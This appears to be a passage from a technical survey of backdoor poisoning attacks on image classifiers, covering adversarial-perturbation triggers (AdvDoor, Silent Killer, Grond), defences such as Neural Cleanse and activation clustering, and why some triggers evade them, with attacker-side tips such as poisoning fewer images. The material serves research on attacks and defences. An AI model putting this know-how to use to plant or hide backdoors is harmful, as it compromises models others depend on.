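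AdvDoor reports that detectors caught less than 29% of the poisoned images, but this figure is hard to interpret because the abstract doesn't say what share of genuine images they flagged. Even when the ranking is uninformative, removing 15% of the class removes about 15% of the poisoned images by chance. Catching 29% of the poisoned images would be about twice as good as guessing if the detectors also flagged 15% of the genuine ones, but a strong result for the defender if they flagged only 1%.

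Removing a fixed share of images also limits how much poison the method can remove when a class is heavily poisoned. In the traffic-sign example, with 10,000 poisoned images and 4,900 genuine ones, removing 15% of the class would eliminate at most 22% of the poison, even with a perfect ranking. A low detection rate can therefore result from the number of poisoned images as well as from the trigger.

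### Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse needs no access to the training set. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, assumed that the defender has the trained model and some correctly labelled images. They reasoned that a backdoor creates a shortcut into the target class. In a clean model, turning every frog, truck and ship into a "bird" takes a large change to the images. In a poisoned model the trigger is enough, so the smallest sufficient change can be no larger than the trigger. In symbols, if δ(t) is the smallest change that sends images of all other classes to class t, then

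δ(t) ≤ size of the trigger ≪ δ(i) for every other class i

The first inequality follows from the definition of a backdoor that works on every image. The second is an assumption about the trigger, which has to be much smaller than any change that would work without a backdoor.

The defender then searches for a trigger, a procedure known as trigger inversion:

1. Choose a class t and find the smallest patch that makes the model put images of all other classes in t.
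2. Repeat the search for every class, which gives one candidate trigger per class.
3. Compare their sizes, and flag any class whose candidate is far smaller than the others.

The search for a patch uses a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and a pattern c. A mask value of 1 replaces the pixel with the pattern, 0 leaves it alone, and values in between mix the two. The defender minimises

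L(f((1 − m)x + mc), t) + λ Σ m

over a set of clean images x. The first term is small when the altered images land in class t. The second adds up the mask values, so it grows with the area of the patch, and the number λ sets how strongly the search favours small patches.

For the comparison in step 3, the defender computes the median size and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from that median. The usual rule, given in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, flags a class whose size is more than 2 MAD from the median. It assumes that the sizes for untriggered classes follow a normal distribution. In practice the defender first multiplies the MAD by about 1.48 so that it matches the standard deviation of such a distribution.

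Suppose a model has ten classes, and nine of them need masks of size 70, 75, 78, 80, 82, 85, 88, 90 and 95. The tenth needs a mask of only 16, the size of a 4 by 4 patch. The median is 81 and the scaled MAD is 9.6. The tenth class lies 65 below the median, or almost 7 scaled MADs, so the defender flags it.

A TUAP changes each pixel only a little but may change all of them, while Neural Cleanse measures a trigger's size by how much of the image its mask replaces. To brighten a mid-grey pixel by 10 steps out of 255, a mask has to mix in about 8% white. Over the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, that gives a mask size of about 80, five times that of the patch. In the invented model above, a size of 80 would fall in the middle of the range, so the defender would flag nothing.

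Other researchers have criticised the same assumption. *A4O* (2025) says that Neural Cleanse assumes a patch-based backdoor, and *IBD* argues that triggers need not be smaller than an image's benign features. Patches do fit the assumption well, and *Hide and Seek* notes that defences which reconstruct the trigger can usually detect attacks that modify a small region.

However, the size of the TUAP is only an upper limit on the size of the patch the search will find. The defender is looking for any patch that sends all images to class t, even one that doesn't resemble the attacker's trigger. Poisoning with a TUAP may make the network more sensitive to certain features of the target class, and a small patch containing strong versions of those features might then work too. This may be one reason detectors caught some AdvDoor models, if Zhang and colleagues used Neural Cleanse.

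A second assumption is that classes without a backdoor have no shortcuts. Wang and colleagues distinguished backdoors from adversarial attacks by arguing that an adversarial change is made for one image and doesn't work on others. Universal perturbations do work on many images, and because TUAPs work on unpoisoned networks, clean models also have shortcuts of a kind. If several classes have them, a planted shortcut stands out less.

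The search also looks for a patch that works on images of all other classes. A one-to-one backdoor doesn't provide such a patch, because its trigger has to work only on images of the source class. Wang and colleagues proposed a separate version of their method for such backdoors. This matters for AdvDoor only if Zhang and colleagues attacked one source class rather than all of them.

Like the detection rate for poisoned images, the rate for models is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. If the ten sizes in a clean model followed a normal distribution, at least one would fall more than two standard deviations below the middle in about a fifth of such models. Real sizes are less regular, and a later method, TABOR, replaced the measure of size partly to reduce false alarms. If a detector flagged 20% of clean models, its 37% for AdvDoor would be much weaker evidence of detection than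 if it flagged none. The abstract gives no figure for clean models, so the 37% could mean anything from modest evasion to near failure of the detectors.

*Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) describes a form of trigger inversion that searches for a small perturbation, rather than a patch, to move a whole class, or several classes, into another. The defender runs the search for every ordered pair of classes, 90 pairs in a ten-class model, and looks for a pair that needs an unusually small perturbation. The method also takes into account that a model confuses some pairs, such as cats and dogs, more easily than others. Its measure of size and its search by pairs make it better suited than Neural Cleanse to a faint trigger, including in a one-to-one attack. The detector was public two years before AdvDoor, so a trigger that evaded a search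 for patches did not necessarily evade the best methods of the time. Abad and colleagues later found that detectors caught AdvDoor models in which the attack had succeeded.

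## What a network learns from relabelled adversarial images

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment suggesting that a perturbation computed on one network can have a special effect on another network trained from scratch. Without such an effect, AdvDoor's trigger would be just an arbitrary faint pattern, which the victim model could learn only from the poisoned images. The experiment investigated why adversarial examples exist, but its training data have nearly the same form as AdvDoor's.

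### Training only on false labels

Ilyas and colleagues first trained an ordinary classifier, a ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10. They then altered every training image in three steps:

1. Choose a target class t.
2. Compute a perturbation, using 100 steps of projected gradient descent, that makes the classifier put the image in t.
3. Replace the image's label with t.

Finally, they trained a new network from scratch on the altered images alone and tested it on ordinary test images with correct labels.

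Each perturbation had an overall length, ‖δ‖₂, of at most 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by about 2.3 steps out of 255. A person would see an unaltered picture with the wrong label.

In one version they chose t at random for each image. In the other they used a fixed rule that moves every class to the next one on the list, so that all birds become "cat" and all frogs become "horse". They repeated both on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine broad classes such as "dog" and "insect". The accuracies on clean test images were:

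| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, labels by the fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give about 10% accuracy. The fixed rule is the stricter test, because every training image labelled "cat" shows a bird. A network that learned from the visible shapes would label clean images of birds as cats and get nearly every test image wrong. To recognise real cats, the network had to learn something about them from the perturbations.

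Ilyas and colleagues explain this with what they call non-robust features. A feature here is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero. In a problem with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[ y f(x) ] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0

where E is the average over the data. It is robust if it stays useful when an attacker perturbs each image in the worst way the budget allows:

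E[ min over δ of y f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, with γ > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict the labels of ordinary images, but a small perturbation can make it indicate the wrong label. Ilyas and colleagues argue that image datasets contain many such features, that networks learn them because training uses anything that predicts the label, and that adversarial perturbations work by changing them.

The experiment changes (x, y) to (x + δ(x), t). AdvDoor makes the same change, but uses a single v instead of a separate δ(x) for each image. Ilyas and colleagues also altered every training image, while a backdoor attacker alters only a few. They tested the network on clean images, while the attacker wants it to respond to perturbed ones. The experiment is still relevant to backdoors because it shows that a network learns some of the same things from perturbed images labelled "cat" as from real cats. Learning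 from clean cats should therefore also make a victim network more sensitive to a perturbation aimed at "cat".

Ilyas and colleagues suggest that universal perturbations are non-robust features too. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a 2020 survey, takes a similar view. It notes that perturbations computed for different images have a lot in common and that universal perturbations exist, and treats these facts together as a sign that classifiers mainly use "simple and brittle features" of their datasets.

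### The replies of 2019

The journal *Distill* published several comments on the paper in August 2019. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the perturbations might also contain faint traces of robust features. He trained a linear classifier on the relabelled data using only ten features from a robust linear model. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy with the random labels and 6.81%, worse than guessing, with the fixed rule. Robust features therefore account for some of the success with random labels, but he found no sign of them in the stricter test with the fixed rule. Goh compares his 23.5% with a total of 88%, which seems to be the figure for Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%, so the share is larger than he suggests. The distinction between robust and non-robust features hardly matters for a backdoor attacker, since either kind would help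 the trigger.

In another comment, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) questioned whether the perturbations were needed at all. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data, had it label the training images, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these unperturbed images with those wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the clean test set. Wallace concludes that the wrong labels pass on information about the network that produced them, which is a form of distillation. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team replied that this was their own explanation in other words. Their experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the new network can't be copying the old one's weights and must be learning similar features.

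The comment that matters most for an attacker is *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019). Nakkiran built perturbations that fool one network and almost no others. He trained a network f and ten more of the same design, f₁ to f₁₀, from different random starting weights, and then minimised

L(f(x + δ), t) + average over i of L(fᵢ(x + δ), y)

The first term pushes f towards the false class, and the second keeps the other ten on the true class. He then repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with the fixed rule, using both ordinary perturbations and his own.

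| Perturbation | Fools f | Fools a newly trained network | Clean accuracy after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, limit of 8/255 per pixel | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's, same limit | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Ordinary, limit of 2.5 on overall length | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran's, same limit | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

Networks trained on Nakkiran's perturbations learned the visible shapes instead. They put more than 70% of clean images in the class that the fixed rule assigns, classifying a bird as a cat, for example. A perturbation that fools the surrogate therefore doesn't necessarily contain features that another network will learn. One of Nakkiran's perturbations, added to many images, might still work as a backdoor trigger because a network can learn any repeated pattern, but training on clean images would not strengthen the trigger.

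Visible shapes also competed with the ordinary perturbations. Under the per-pixel limit, the new network followed the shapes on 40.4% of clean test images and gave the correct class on 23.7%. Under the limit on overall length, it followed the shapes on 27.3% and gave the correct class on 33.2%. Engstrom and colleagues say that the perturbations had more influence than the shapes in their fixed-rule data, but Nakkiran's figures suggest that this depends on the set-up. The shapes should matter less in a backdoor attack, because the training set also contains many correctly labelled images of the same animals.

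Nakkiran also pointed out that the experiment implies an attack with no false labels. Suppose an attacker perturbs every bird towards "cat" but leaves the label as "bird", and does the same for the other classes. The network then learns to classify real cats as birds. He estimated that such a model would give the shifted label 43.7% of the time, the figure from the original experiment. This attack ruins the model's accuracy on ordinary images and has no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor, but it depends on the same features.

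### A theory for simple networks

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer and two classes, labelled +1 and −1. They assumed that the training images, treated as lists of numbers, are nearly at right angles to one another. Earlier work had shown that such a network, after long enough training, classifies an image z by the sign of

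F(z) = Σ λₙ yₙ (xₙ · z)

where xₙ and yₙ are the training images and their labels, and the λₙ are positive weights. Each training image in effect votes for its own class, with more force the more z resembles it. The perturbation of length ε that moves an image furthest towards class t is then

v = ε t (Σ λₙ yₙ xₙ) / ‖Σ λₙ yₙ xₙ‖

This is a blend of the training images, with those of class t added and those of the other class subtracted. It contains what distinguishes the two classes in the data, though it may look like noise.

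In this formula, v doesn't depend on the image being perturbed, so every image aimed at class t gets the same v. In this simple case, the separate perturbations of Ilyas and colleagues become a single TUAP, and their data differ from AdvDoor's mainly in how many images the experimenter alters.

Kumano and colleagues then worked out how a new network classifies z after training on the relabelled images. It uses the sign of a sum:

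(effect of the falsely labelled images) + ε F(z) / ‖Σ λₙ yₙ xₙ‖

The second term always has the same sign as F(z), so it pushes the output toward the original network's answer. If the false labels are random, their effects partly cancel. For a z that slightly resembles many training images, the first term is of order d/N and the second of order d/√N, where d is the number of pixel values and N the number of images. With enough images, the second term is larger. A test image that closely resembles a few training images can be an exception.

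The main weakness is the assumption about right angles, which requires ε to be of order √(d/N). Researchers normally use perturbations of order √d, which is more than 200 times larger for 50,000 images, ignoring constants. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) drops the condition on the data, but its proof needs a very wide hidden layer.

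For deeper networks, the evidence is still experimental. Kumano and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with a limit on how much each pixel could change, as most faint triggers use, and got 77.2% accuracy with random labels and 51.5% with the fixed rule. On MNIST, the same two tests gave 89.1% and 10.3%. The second figure is no better than guessing, so the strength of the effect varies a lot with the data.

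### The head start in a linear example

A linear classifier shows how much a backdoor attacker could gain. Its score is w · x + b, and a positive score means the target class. Suppose each of the 3,072 weights in w is either +0.02 or −0.02, and a picture of a frog scores −4. The attacker can change each value in the picture by at most 10/255, or about 0.039.

An attacker who knows the weights raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers the others. All the changes push the score up, so together they add

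3,072 × 0.02 × 10/255 ≈ 2.4

If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the changes cancel. The sum of n random signs is typically about √n in size, and √3,072 is about 55, so the pattern adds or subtracts roughly

55 × 0.02 × 10/255 ≈ 0.04

The frog now scores −1.6 with the matched pattern, so poisoned training has to supply the remaining 1.6 to bring the score to zero. With the random pattern it scores about −4, so training has to supply about 4.

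Neither pattern changes this image's classification without poisoning, so both would count as failures in a no-poison baseline. That baseline measures only whether a trigger moves an image across the decision boundary, not how close the image gets. The traffic-sign trigger of Liao and colleagues rarely worked on an unpoisoned model at this budget, but it may still have moved images much closer to the boundary.

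Now suppose the model trains on a poisoned frog with the target label. One step of gradient descent changes the weights by

Δw = η g (x + v)

where η is the learning rate and g is a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the size of the model's error. The x in this formula also raises the score of frogs without the trigger, which training on correctly labelled frogs undoes. That leaves the change due to v, which raises the trigger's contribution to the score, w · v, by η g ‖v‖². Both patterns change every value by 10/255, so for both

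‖v‖² = 3,072 × (10/255)² ≈ 4.7

For a given error, then, a training step strengthens either pattern by the same amount. The matched pattern reaches the boundary sooner because it starts closer to it. At a constant g, the random pattern would need 2.5 times as much poisoned training to get there. With the usual logistic loss, the ratio is about two, because the model's larger error on the random pattern makes the early steps bigger.

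These numbers may not hold for real networks. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) shows that a classifier can reach perfect accuracy on simple artificial data even when nearly all its training labels are wrong, but notes that this doesn't carry over to CIFAR-10. In a deep network, the gradient also changes from image to image and throughout training. The example shows where a head start could come from, but experiments are needed to measure its size.

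### When the victim gets the head start

The example assumed that the attacker knew the victim's weights. A victim trained from scratch starts with random weights, so a TUAP initially has no more effect than a random pattern. Its advantage appears only as the victim learns from the clean images what distinguishes the target class. If the network learned to recognise the trigger before it had learned much about the classes, computing the trigger on a surrogate would have helped the attacker little. In the update attacks of Liao and colleagues, the victim had already trained on clean data, so any advantage was present from the first poisoned batch.

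The victim must also learn features like the surrogate's. In the linear example, suppose that three-quarters of the victim's weights have the same signs as the surrogate's. The matching weights add 1.8 to the score and the others subtract 0.6, so the trigger adds 1.2 and poisoned training has to supply the remaining 2.8. If only half the signs agree, as expected by chance, the trigger adds nothing to the score.

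Ilyas and colleagues found evidence of this dependence in real networks. They trained five architectures on the fixed-rule images they had made with the ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that reached higher accuracy on clean images. According to Engstrom and colleagues, Nakkiran's perturbations fit the same trend, since they don't transfer to other networks and networks trained on them don't learn to classify clean images.

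The training method seems to matter even more than the architecture. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, made datasets that contain mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, then trained networks on them in four ways. One used labels, and the other three were self-supervised, meaning that the network learns from images without labels, for instance by filling in hidden parts. They divided each method's accuracy by its accuracy on natural images. The lowest of the four ratios on CIFAR-10 was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between training methods, even when the networks had the same architecture.

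Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training, and compare them to backdoor patterns. This counts against calling non-robust features real properties of cats or birds, but it doesn't weaken an attack in which surrogate and victim both learn from labels. If the victim is built on a self-supervised network, though, a trigger from a surrogate trained on labels might have little or no initial advantage.

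*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes superposition as another alternative to the feature account. Superposition is the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. If adversarial perturbations exploit this interference, the attacker's advantage would presumably depend on whether features overlap in similar ways in the surrogate and victim networks.

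### Backdoors without a head start

A trigger doesn't need any of this to work. Almost all the success of the patch that Huang and colleagues tested came from poisoning. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested two dirty-label attacks of the BadNets type on CIFAR-10. With 5% of the training set poisoned, the models correctly classified only 12.92% and 10.67% of test images containing the trigger. A completely successful attack would still leave 10% correct, because those images belong to the target class anyway, so a better trigger could hardly have improved either attack. At 1.5% poisoning, the figures were 19.90% and 49.57%, which leaves more room for improvement.

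The linear example suggests why patches do so well. A 4 by 4 pixel patch that changes each of its 48 values by half the brightness range has ‖v‖² = 48 × 0.25 = 12, compared with 4.7 for the faint patterns. Each poisoned image therefore strengthens the model's response to the patch about 2.5 times as much, enough to make up for the missing head start. A faint trigger has a smaller norm, so a head start could reduce the budget or the number of poisoned images an attacker needs. The computed trigger outperformed the grid on traffic signs, which fits this explanation, although the grid's squared norm was also only a quarter as large.

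But the norm and the head start can't be the whole explanation. In the linear model, a checkerboard would typically do no better than a random pattern, yet Yang and colleagues planted one with just 20 correctly labelled images, while a trigger optimised on a surrogate failed. Some patterns must be much easier than others for a convolutional network to learn, which the linear model doesn't account for.

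### Telling a trigger from a natural feature

If a trigger consists of features that clean images already contain, it is unclear what a defender should look for. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that this problem is general, and that nobody can distinguish a backdoor trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" whenever a hat appeared, although no image was clearly mislabelled and some cats do wear hats. They also describe triggers that nobody planted. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model predict "tennis ball", and earlier researchers had found that deer antlers have a similar effect on CIFAR-10.

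Every defence therefore needs an assumption, and Khaddaj and colleagues propose that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let g(k) be the average margin by which models favour the target label on triggered images when k of the training images contain the trigger. The strength of the trigger is the effect of one more such image:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

They justify the assumption by arguing that the trigger should do little without poisoned images, so g(0) is low. If the attack works with p poisoned images, g(p) is high. Somewhere between 0 and p, g must therefore rise steeply, at least as fast as its average rate of (g(p) − g(0))/p.

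To estimate these strengths, they trained 100,000 networks on random subsets of the data for each attack. They then removed the images that seemed to carry the strongest feature and trained again. In all four dirty-label tests, accuracy on triggered images rose to between 83% and 85%. Activation clustering, a standard detector, barely changed that accuracy in any test, so even ordinary triggers can escape it.

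The tests covered ordinary dirty-label and clean-label attacks but not TUAP triggers, for which the first step of the justification may fail. Khaddaj and colleagues say they would consider a model to have "already been compromised" if a trigger worked without poisoned images. Adversarial perturbations work on many clean models, so those models would count as compromised by that standard, and g(0) can be high.

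In the linear example, suppose the attacker uses 500 poisoned images and both patterns end with a score of +4. The random pattern's score has risen by 8, or 0.016 per image, and the matched pattern's by 5.6, or about 0.011. The matched trigger is the weaker feature by this measure and might be harder to find. But an attacker could instead use the head start to poison fewer images. With 350, the same rise of 5.6 is also 0.016 per image. Based on strength alone, the method should then find the matched trigger about as easily as the random one.

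Removing the poisoned images would also help less against an adversarial perturbation than against a patch. The exact pattern v occurs only in the poisoned images, but if the feature account is right, the features it exploits also occur in clean images of the target class, and the victim will learn them anyway. Removing every poisoned image lowers the trigger's success rate only to what it would be without poisoning, which is close to zero for a patch but can be high for an adversarial perturbation.

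## The same trigger with correct labels: Silent Killer, 2023

An AdvDoor attacker adds a perturbation to a training image and gives the image a false label. In *Silent Killer*, Lederer and colleagues used the perturbation but kept the correct labels, which helps to show what the false label contributes.

They call the basic version CL-TUAP, for clean-label TUAP. As in AdvDoor, the attacker computes a TUAP on a clean surrogate, say one that pushes frogs towards the class "bird". But the attacker then adds the perturbation to pictures of birds, which keep the label "bird":

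(x, t) → (x + v, t), where x already belongs to class t

After the victim model has trained on these pictures, the attacker adds v to a picture of a frog and hopes that the model classifies it as a bird. The attack is one-to-one, with a single source class (frog) and a single target class (bird). The training data contained no frogs with the trigger, so the attack works only if what the model learned from triggered birds carries over to frogs.

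### Competition from the ordinary features

Lederer and colleagues expect correct labels to weaken the attack because a correctly labelled bird, unlike a mislabelled frog, already fits its label without the trigger. Turner and colleagues gave the same reason for patches, and Kirci and Gursoy (2025) give it for text classifiers in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*. *Silent Killer* also hypothesises that the attack's success depends on how easy the ordinary features are to learn. A network that finds birds easy to recognise soon reaches a low error and may never learn to use the trigger, but the trigger is a useful extra clue when birds are hard to recognise.

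The linear example from the previous section gives rough numbers for this idea. One training step strengthens the model's response to the trigger by η g ‖v‖². With the logistic loss and the target label, g = 1/(1 + eˢ), where s is the image's score. The frog with the matched pattern scored −1.6, so g = 0.83. Suppose a picture of a bird scores +4. The matched pattern raises this to +6.4, where g is only 0.0017, so the mislabelled frog strengthens the trigger about 500 times as much. A random pattern would leave the bird at about +4, where g is 0.018. On correctly labelled images, a TUAP therefore reduces how much the model learns from the trigger, because it makes a bird look even more like a bird. The difference is much smaller early in training, when all scores are close to zero and g is about one half.

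Lederer and colleagues infer their hypothesis from success rates. They didn't look inside the victim network to see which features it used.

### Success rates with the labels left alone

On MNIST, Silent Killer attacked a small network with two convolutional layers. It poisoned 600 images, 1% of the training set, with a perturbation budget of 64/255, and tried all 90 ordered pairs of digits. The success rate averaged 78.72% but varied widely between pairs. The attack made the network classify a 3 as a 1 only 24.65% of the time, and a 0 as a 4 only 26.53% of the time.

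On CIFAR-10, Silent Killer poisoned 500 images, again 1% of the training set, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The average success rate over 24 randomly chosen class pairs was 82.43% for a ResNet-18, 94.11% for a MobileNetV2 and 96.3% for a VGG11. For the dirty-label version of the attack, the paper quotes CIFAR-10 success rates of 96% to 100% from earlier work, in line with the figure of about 98% in AdvDoor's abstract. It did not rerun that version on its own networks and class pairs, so the size of the gap between the two versions is uncertain.

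Some digit pairs may instead have been weak because their perturbations were poor at pushing one digit towards another, whatever the network learned from the poisoned images. In that case, the failures should match the pairs whose perturbations do badly on an unpoisoned network. If easy ordinary features were the cause, attacks on the same target digit should tend to fail together, whatever the source digit.

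### Gradient alignment

The full Silent Killer attack adds a second stage, which Lederer and colleagues adapted from an earlier attack called Sleeper Agent. When a network trains on an image, the gradient of the loss determines how its weights change. The attacker wants the changes that would make the network classify triggered frogs as birds. A false label would produce them directly. Gradient alignment instead alters the correctly labelled birds until training on them changes the weights in a similar direction:

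1. On the surrogate, compute the average gradient a for triggered frogs with the label "bird".
2. Compute the average gradient b for the poisoned birds with their correct label.
3. Measure how far the two directions differ:

   A = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

4. Adjust the perturbation on each bird slightly to reduce A, clip it to the budget, and repeat.

A is 0 when the gradients point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Every bird image starts with the perturbation v but ends with a different one of its own. At test time the attacker still uses v. The attacker also poisons the images with the largest gradients, which influence training the most.

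Alignment raised the average success rate to 97.03% on MNIST and to between 90.65% and 98.52% on CIFAR-10. *Silent Killer*'s version of the attack in *Narcissus* (2022) reached 59% to 85% on CIFAR-10 under the same budget. The improvement from alignment is consistent with *Silent Killer*'s hypothesis but doesn't confirm it, because alignment optimises directly for what the attacker wants and could also help if the original failures had a different cause.

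A 2020 experiment on video gives more specific support. *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, by Zhao, Ma and colleagues, used a small universal adversarial patch on correctly labelled videos from UCF-101, a set of clips in 101 classes of human action. With 30% of the target class poisoned, the patch succeeded 61.1% of the time, while a fixed patch never did. The researchers then also perturbed the poisoned videos to make their ordinary features misleading, which raised the success rate to 82.2%. On a second video dataset, the same step raised it from 69.2% to 81.0%. This step tests the hypothesis properly because it weakens the competing features without changing the trigger.

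But the trigger also seems to work only if some examples of the class are left unaltered. When Zhao and colleagues poisoned every video in the target class, the success rate fell to almost zero. They suspect that the network relied on other patterns and learned little about the class's original features, which the trigger was computed to imitate.

### How much the trigger does without poisoning

Lederer and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 triggers on networks of the same design trained on clean data. This no-poison baseline is in the first column:

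| Victim | No poisoning | CL-TUAP | With gradient alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 46.07% | 82.43% | 90.65% |
| VGG11 | 74.47% | 96.30% | 98.51% |
| MobileNetV2 | 55.84% | 94.11% | 98.52% |

The baseline was between half and three-quarters of the final success rate. Adding the trigger to correctly labelled images raised the success rate by another 22 to 38 percentage points, and alignment raised it by 2 to 8 more. The differences are approximate because the baseline comes from a separate set of runs, in which the full attack did slightly worse. Clean accuracy hardly changed.

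Poisoning also made the attack more consistent. Without it, the standard deviation of success rates was about 20 points, so a trigger might work well for one pair of classes and badly for another. With the full attack, it was 2 to 6 points.

Lederer and colleagues describe the attack as successful with only 50 poisoned images, but the trigger already worked on about half of the images or more without any poisoning. They also say that activation clustering didn't weaken the attack significantly, but it cut the success rate from about 98% to 71.28% on what appears, from the clean accuracy they give, to be the MobileNetV2. The rate without poisoning was about 56%, so the defence removed more than half of what poisoning had added, although it also reduced clean accuracy from 82.64% to 73.13%.

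Silent Killer reports no such baseline for its other tests. In a test on ten ImageNet classes, poisoning 185 images made a ResNet-18 classify sharks as cocks 76% of the time. This experiment is described as preliminary and covered a single pair of classes. Another test replaced the faint trigger with an 8 by 8 pixel patch and used gradient alignment throughout. An arbitrary coloured patch succeeded 15% to 57% of the time, depending on the network, and a patch optimised on the surrogate succeeded 42% to 97% of the time. Some of that improvement may come from the optimised patch's effect on a clean network, since there was no limit on how much the patch could change the pixels.

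*Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* (Yasur, Lederer and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 clean-label attacks on image classifiers. It also proposes a standard way of reporting results, because studies are hard to compare.

### Transfer between architectures

All the results in the table assume that the attacker knows the victim's architecture. When the surrogate had a different one, the full attack became much less even:

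| Surrogate | ResNet-18 victim | VGG11 victim | MobileNetV2 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 90.65% | 81.60% | 90.92% |
| VGG11 | 76.97% | 98.51% | 95.56% |
| MobileNetV2 | 32.44% | 77.53% | 98.52% |

How well the attack transfers depends on which model is the surrogate. A ResNet-18 surrogate worked well against MobileNetV2, but a MobileNetV2 surrogate succeeded against ResNet-18 less than a third of the time. A trigger computed on another ResNet-18 succeeded 46% of the time without any poisoning, so in this case choosing a better surrogate would have helped the attacker more than poisoning 500 images did.

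Lederer and colleagues give no-poison baselines only for matched architectures. The VGG11 figures of 77.53% and 81.60% are close to the 74.47% baseline for a matched surrogate, but a trigger from another architecture would probably have a lower baseline, as it did in the tests by Huang and colleagues. Poisoning may therefore have added more than the difference between these figures and 74.47%.

### The same trigger with both kinds of label

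*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Koffas and colleagues, 2025) tests one trigger under both correct and false labels, a comparison that Silent Killer lacks. Its attack, Grond, also uses a TUAP computed on a surrogate model. Grond is many-to-one and has a budget of 8/255, half that of Silent Killer.

Grond's attacker is stronger, however, because they also control the training. After each pass through the data, the attacker finds the parts of the network that are unusually sensitive to input and replaces the weights of those parts with the layer's average. This spreads the backdoor over many neurons, making it harder to remove. The step seems to have little effect on the attack's success when there is no defence. On one architecture, the success rate was 96.81% without it and 96.86% with it.

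On CIFAR-10, with "bird" as the target class and a ResNet-18 as the victim, the success rates were:

| Poisoning rate | Correct labels | False labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98.04% | 100% |
| 1% | 93.51% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 92.91% | 100% |

False labels raised the success rate by only 2 to 7 points, to 100%. With correct labels and 5% poisoning, random noise of the same maximum size succeeded 1.28% of the time, so the choice of pattern made far more difference than the label. Xu and colleagues don't report the TUAP's success on a clean network, so it isn't clear how much of its advantage existed before poisoning. A clean-label trigger also doesn't have to resemble the target class. Yang and colleagues' checkerboard competes with the ordinary features by standing out from natural images.

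Two smaller experiments by Xu and colleagues bear on the hypothesis about competing features. In one, the trigger was a small picture of a car pasted onto 5% of the training images. With correct labels, the attack succeeded 74.64% of the time when the target class was cars and 94.42% when it was aeroplanes. A small car adds little information to a picture that already shows a car, so learning the trigger helps the network less. With false labels, the success rate was 100% for both classes.

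The other experiment added the TUAP to birds as before, but also to correctly labelled images of every other class. When the poisoning rate in each of those classes was half the rate for birds, the attack's success fell to 1.43%. Even when it was a hundredth of the rate for birds, success was only 26.83%. The network evidently stopped using the trigger once the trigger no longer predicted the label. This supports the assumption behind the hypothesis, but not the specific claim that easily recognised classes are harder to attack.

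Grond also transferred more evenly across architectures than Silent Killer. Triggers made with a ResNet-18 surrogate succeeded 92% to 96% of the time on four other architectures, and on three of them they did better than triggers made with a surrogate of the same architecture as the victim. These tests used a poisoning rate of 5%, five times that of Silent Killer, and the higher rate may have made up for weaker triggers.

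These results suggest that in a dirty-label attack such as AdvDoor, the false label mainly makes success more certain. The false label matters far more when the trigger is a patch, which mostly failed with correct labels in the tests by Turner and colleagues. Part of AdvDoor's success may come from the perturbation alone, as it did in Silent Killer.

False labels can also make a backdoor easier to remove. Xu and colleagues applied FT-SAM, a defence that retrains the finished model on a small set of clean images and reduces unusually large weights. With correct labels, Grond still succeeded 77% to 80% of the time. With false labels, the success rate fell to zero at 5% poisoning and 46.97% at 1%, but remained 99.04% at 0.5%. If that pattern holds more widely, an attacker who uses false labels would do better to poison fewer images.

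## Two later versions: GN-TUAP and UIBDiffusion

Silent Killer kept AdvDoor's trigger but changed the labels. Two later attacks keep the false output. GN-TUAP (2024) adds random noise while the attacker computes the perturbation. UIBDiffusion, presented at a computer-vision conference in 2025, targets image-generation models instead of classifiers.

### The complaint about AdvDoor's trigger

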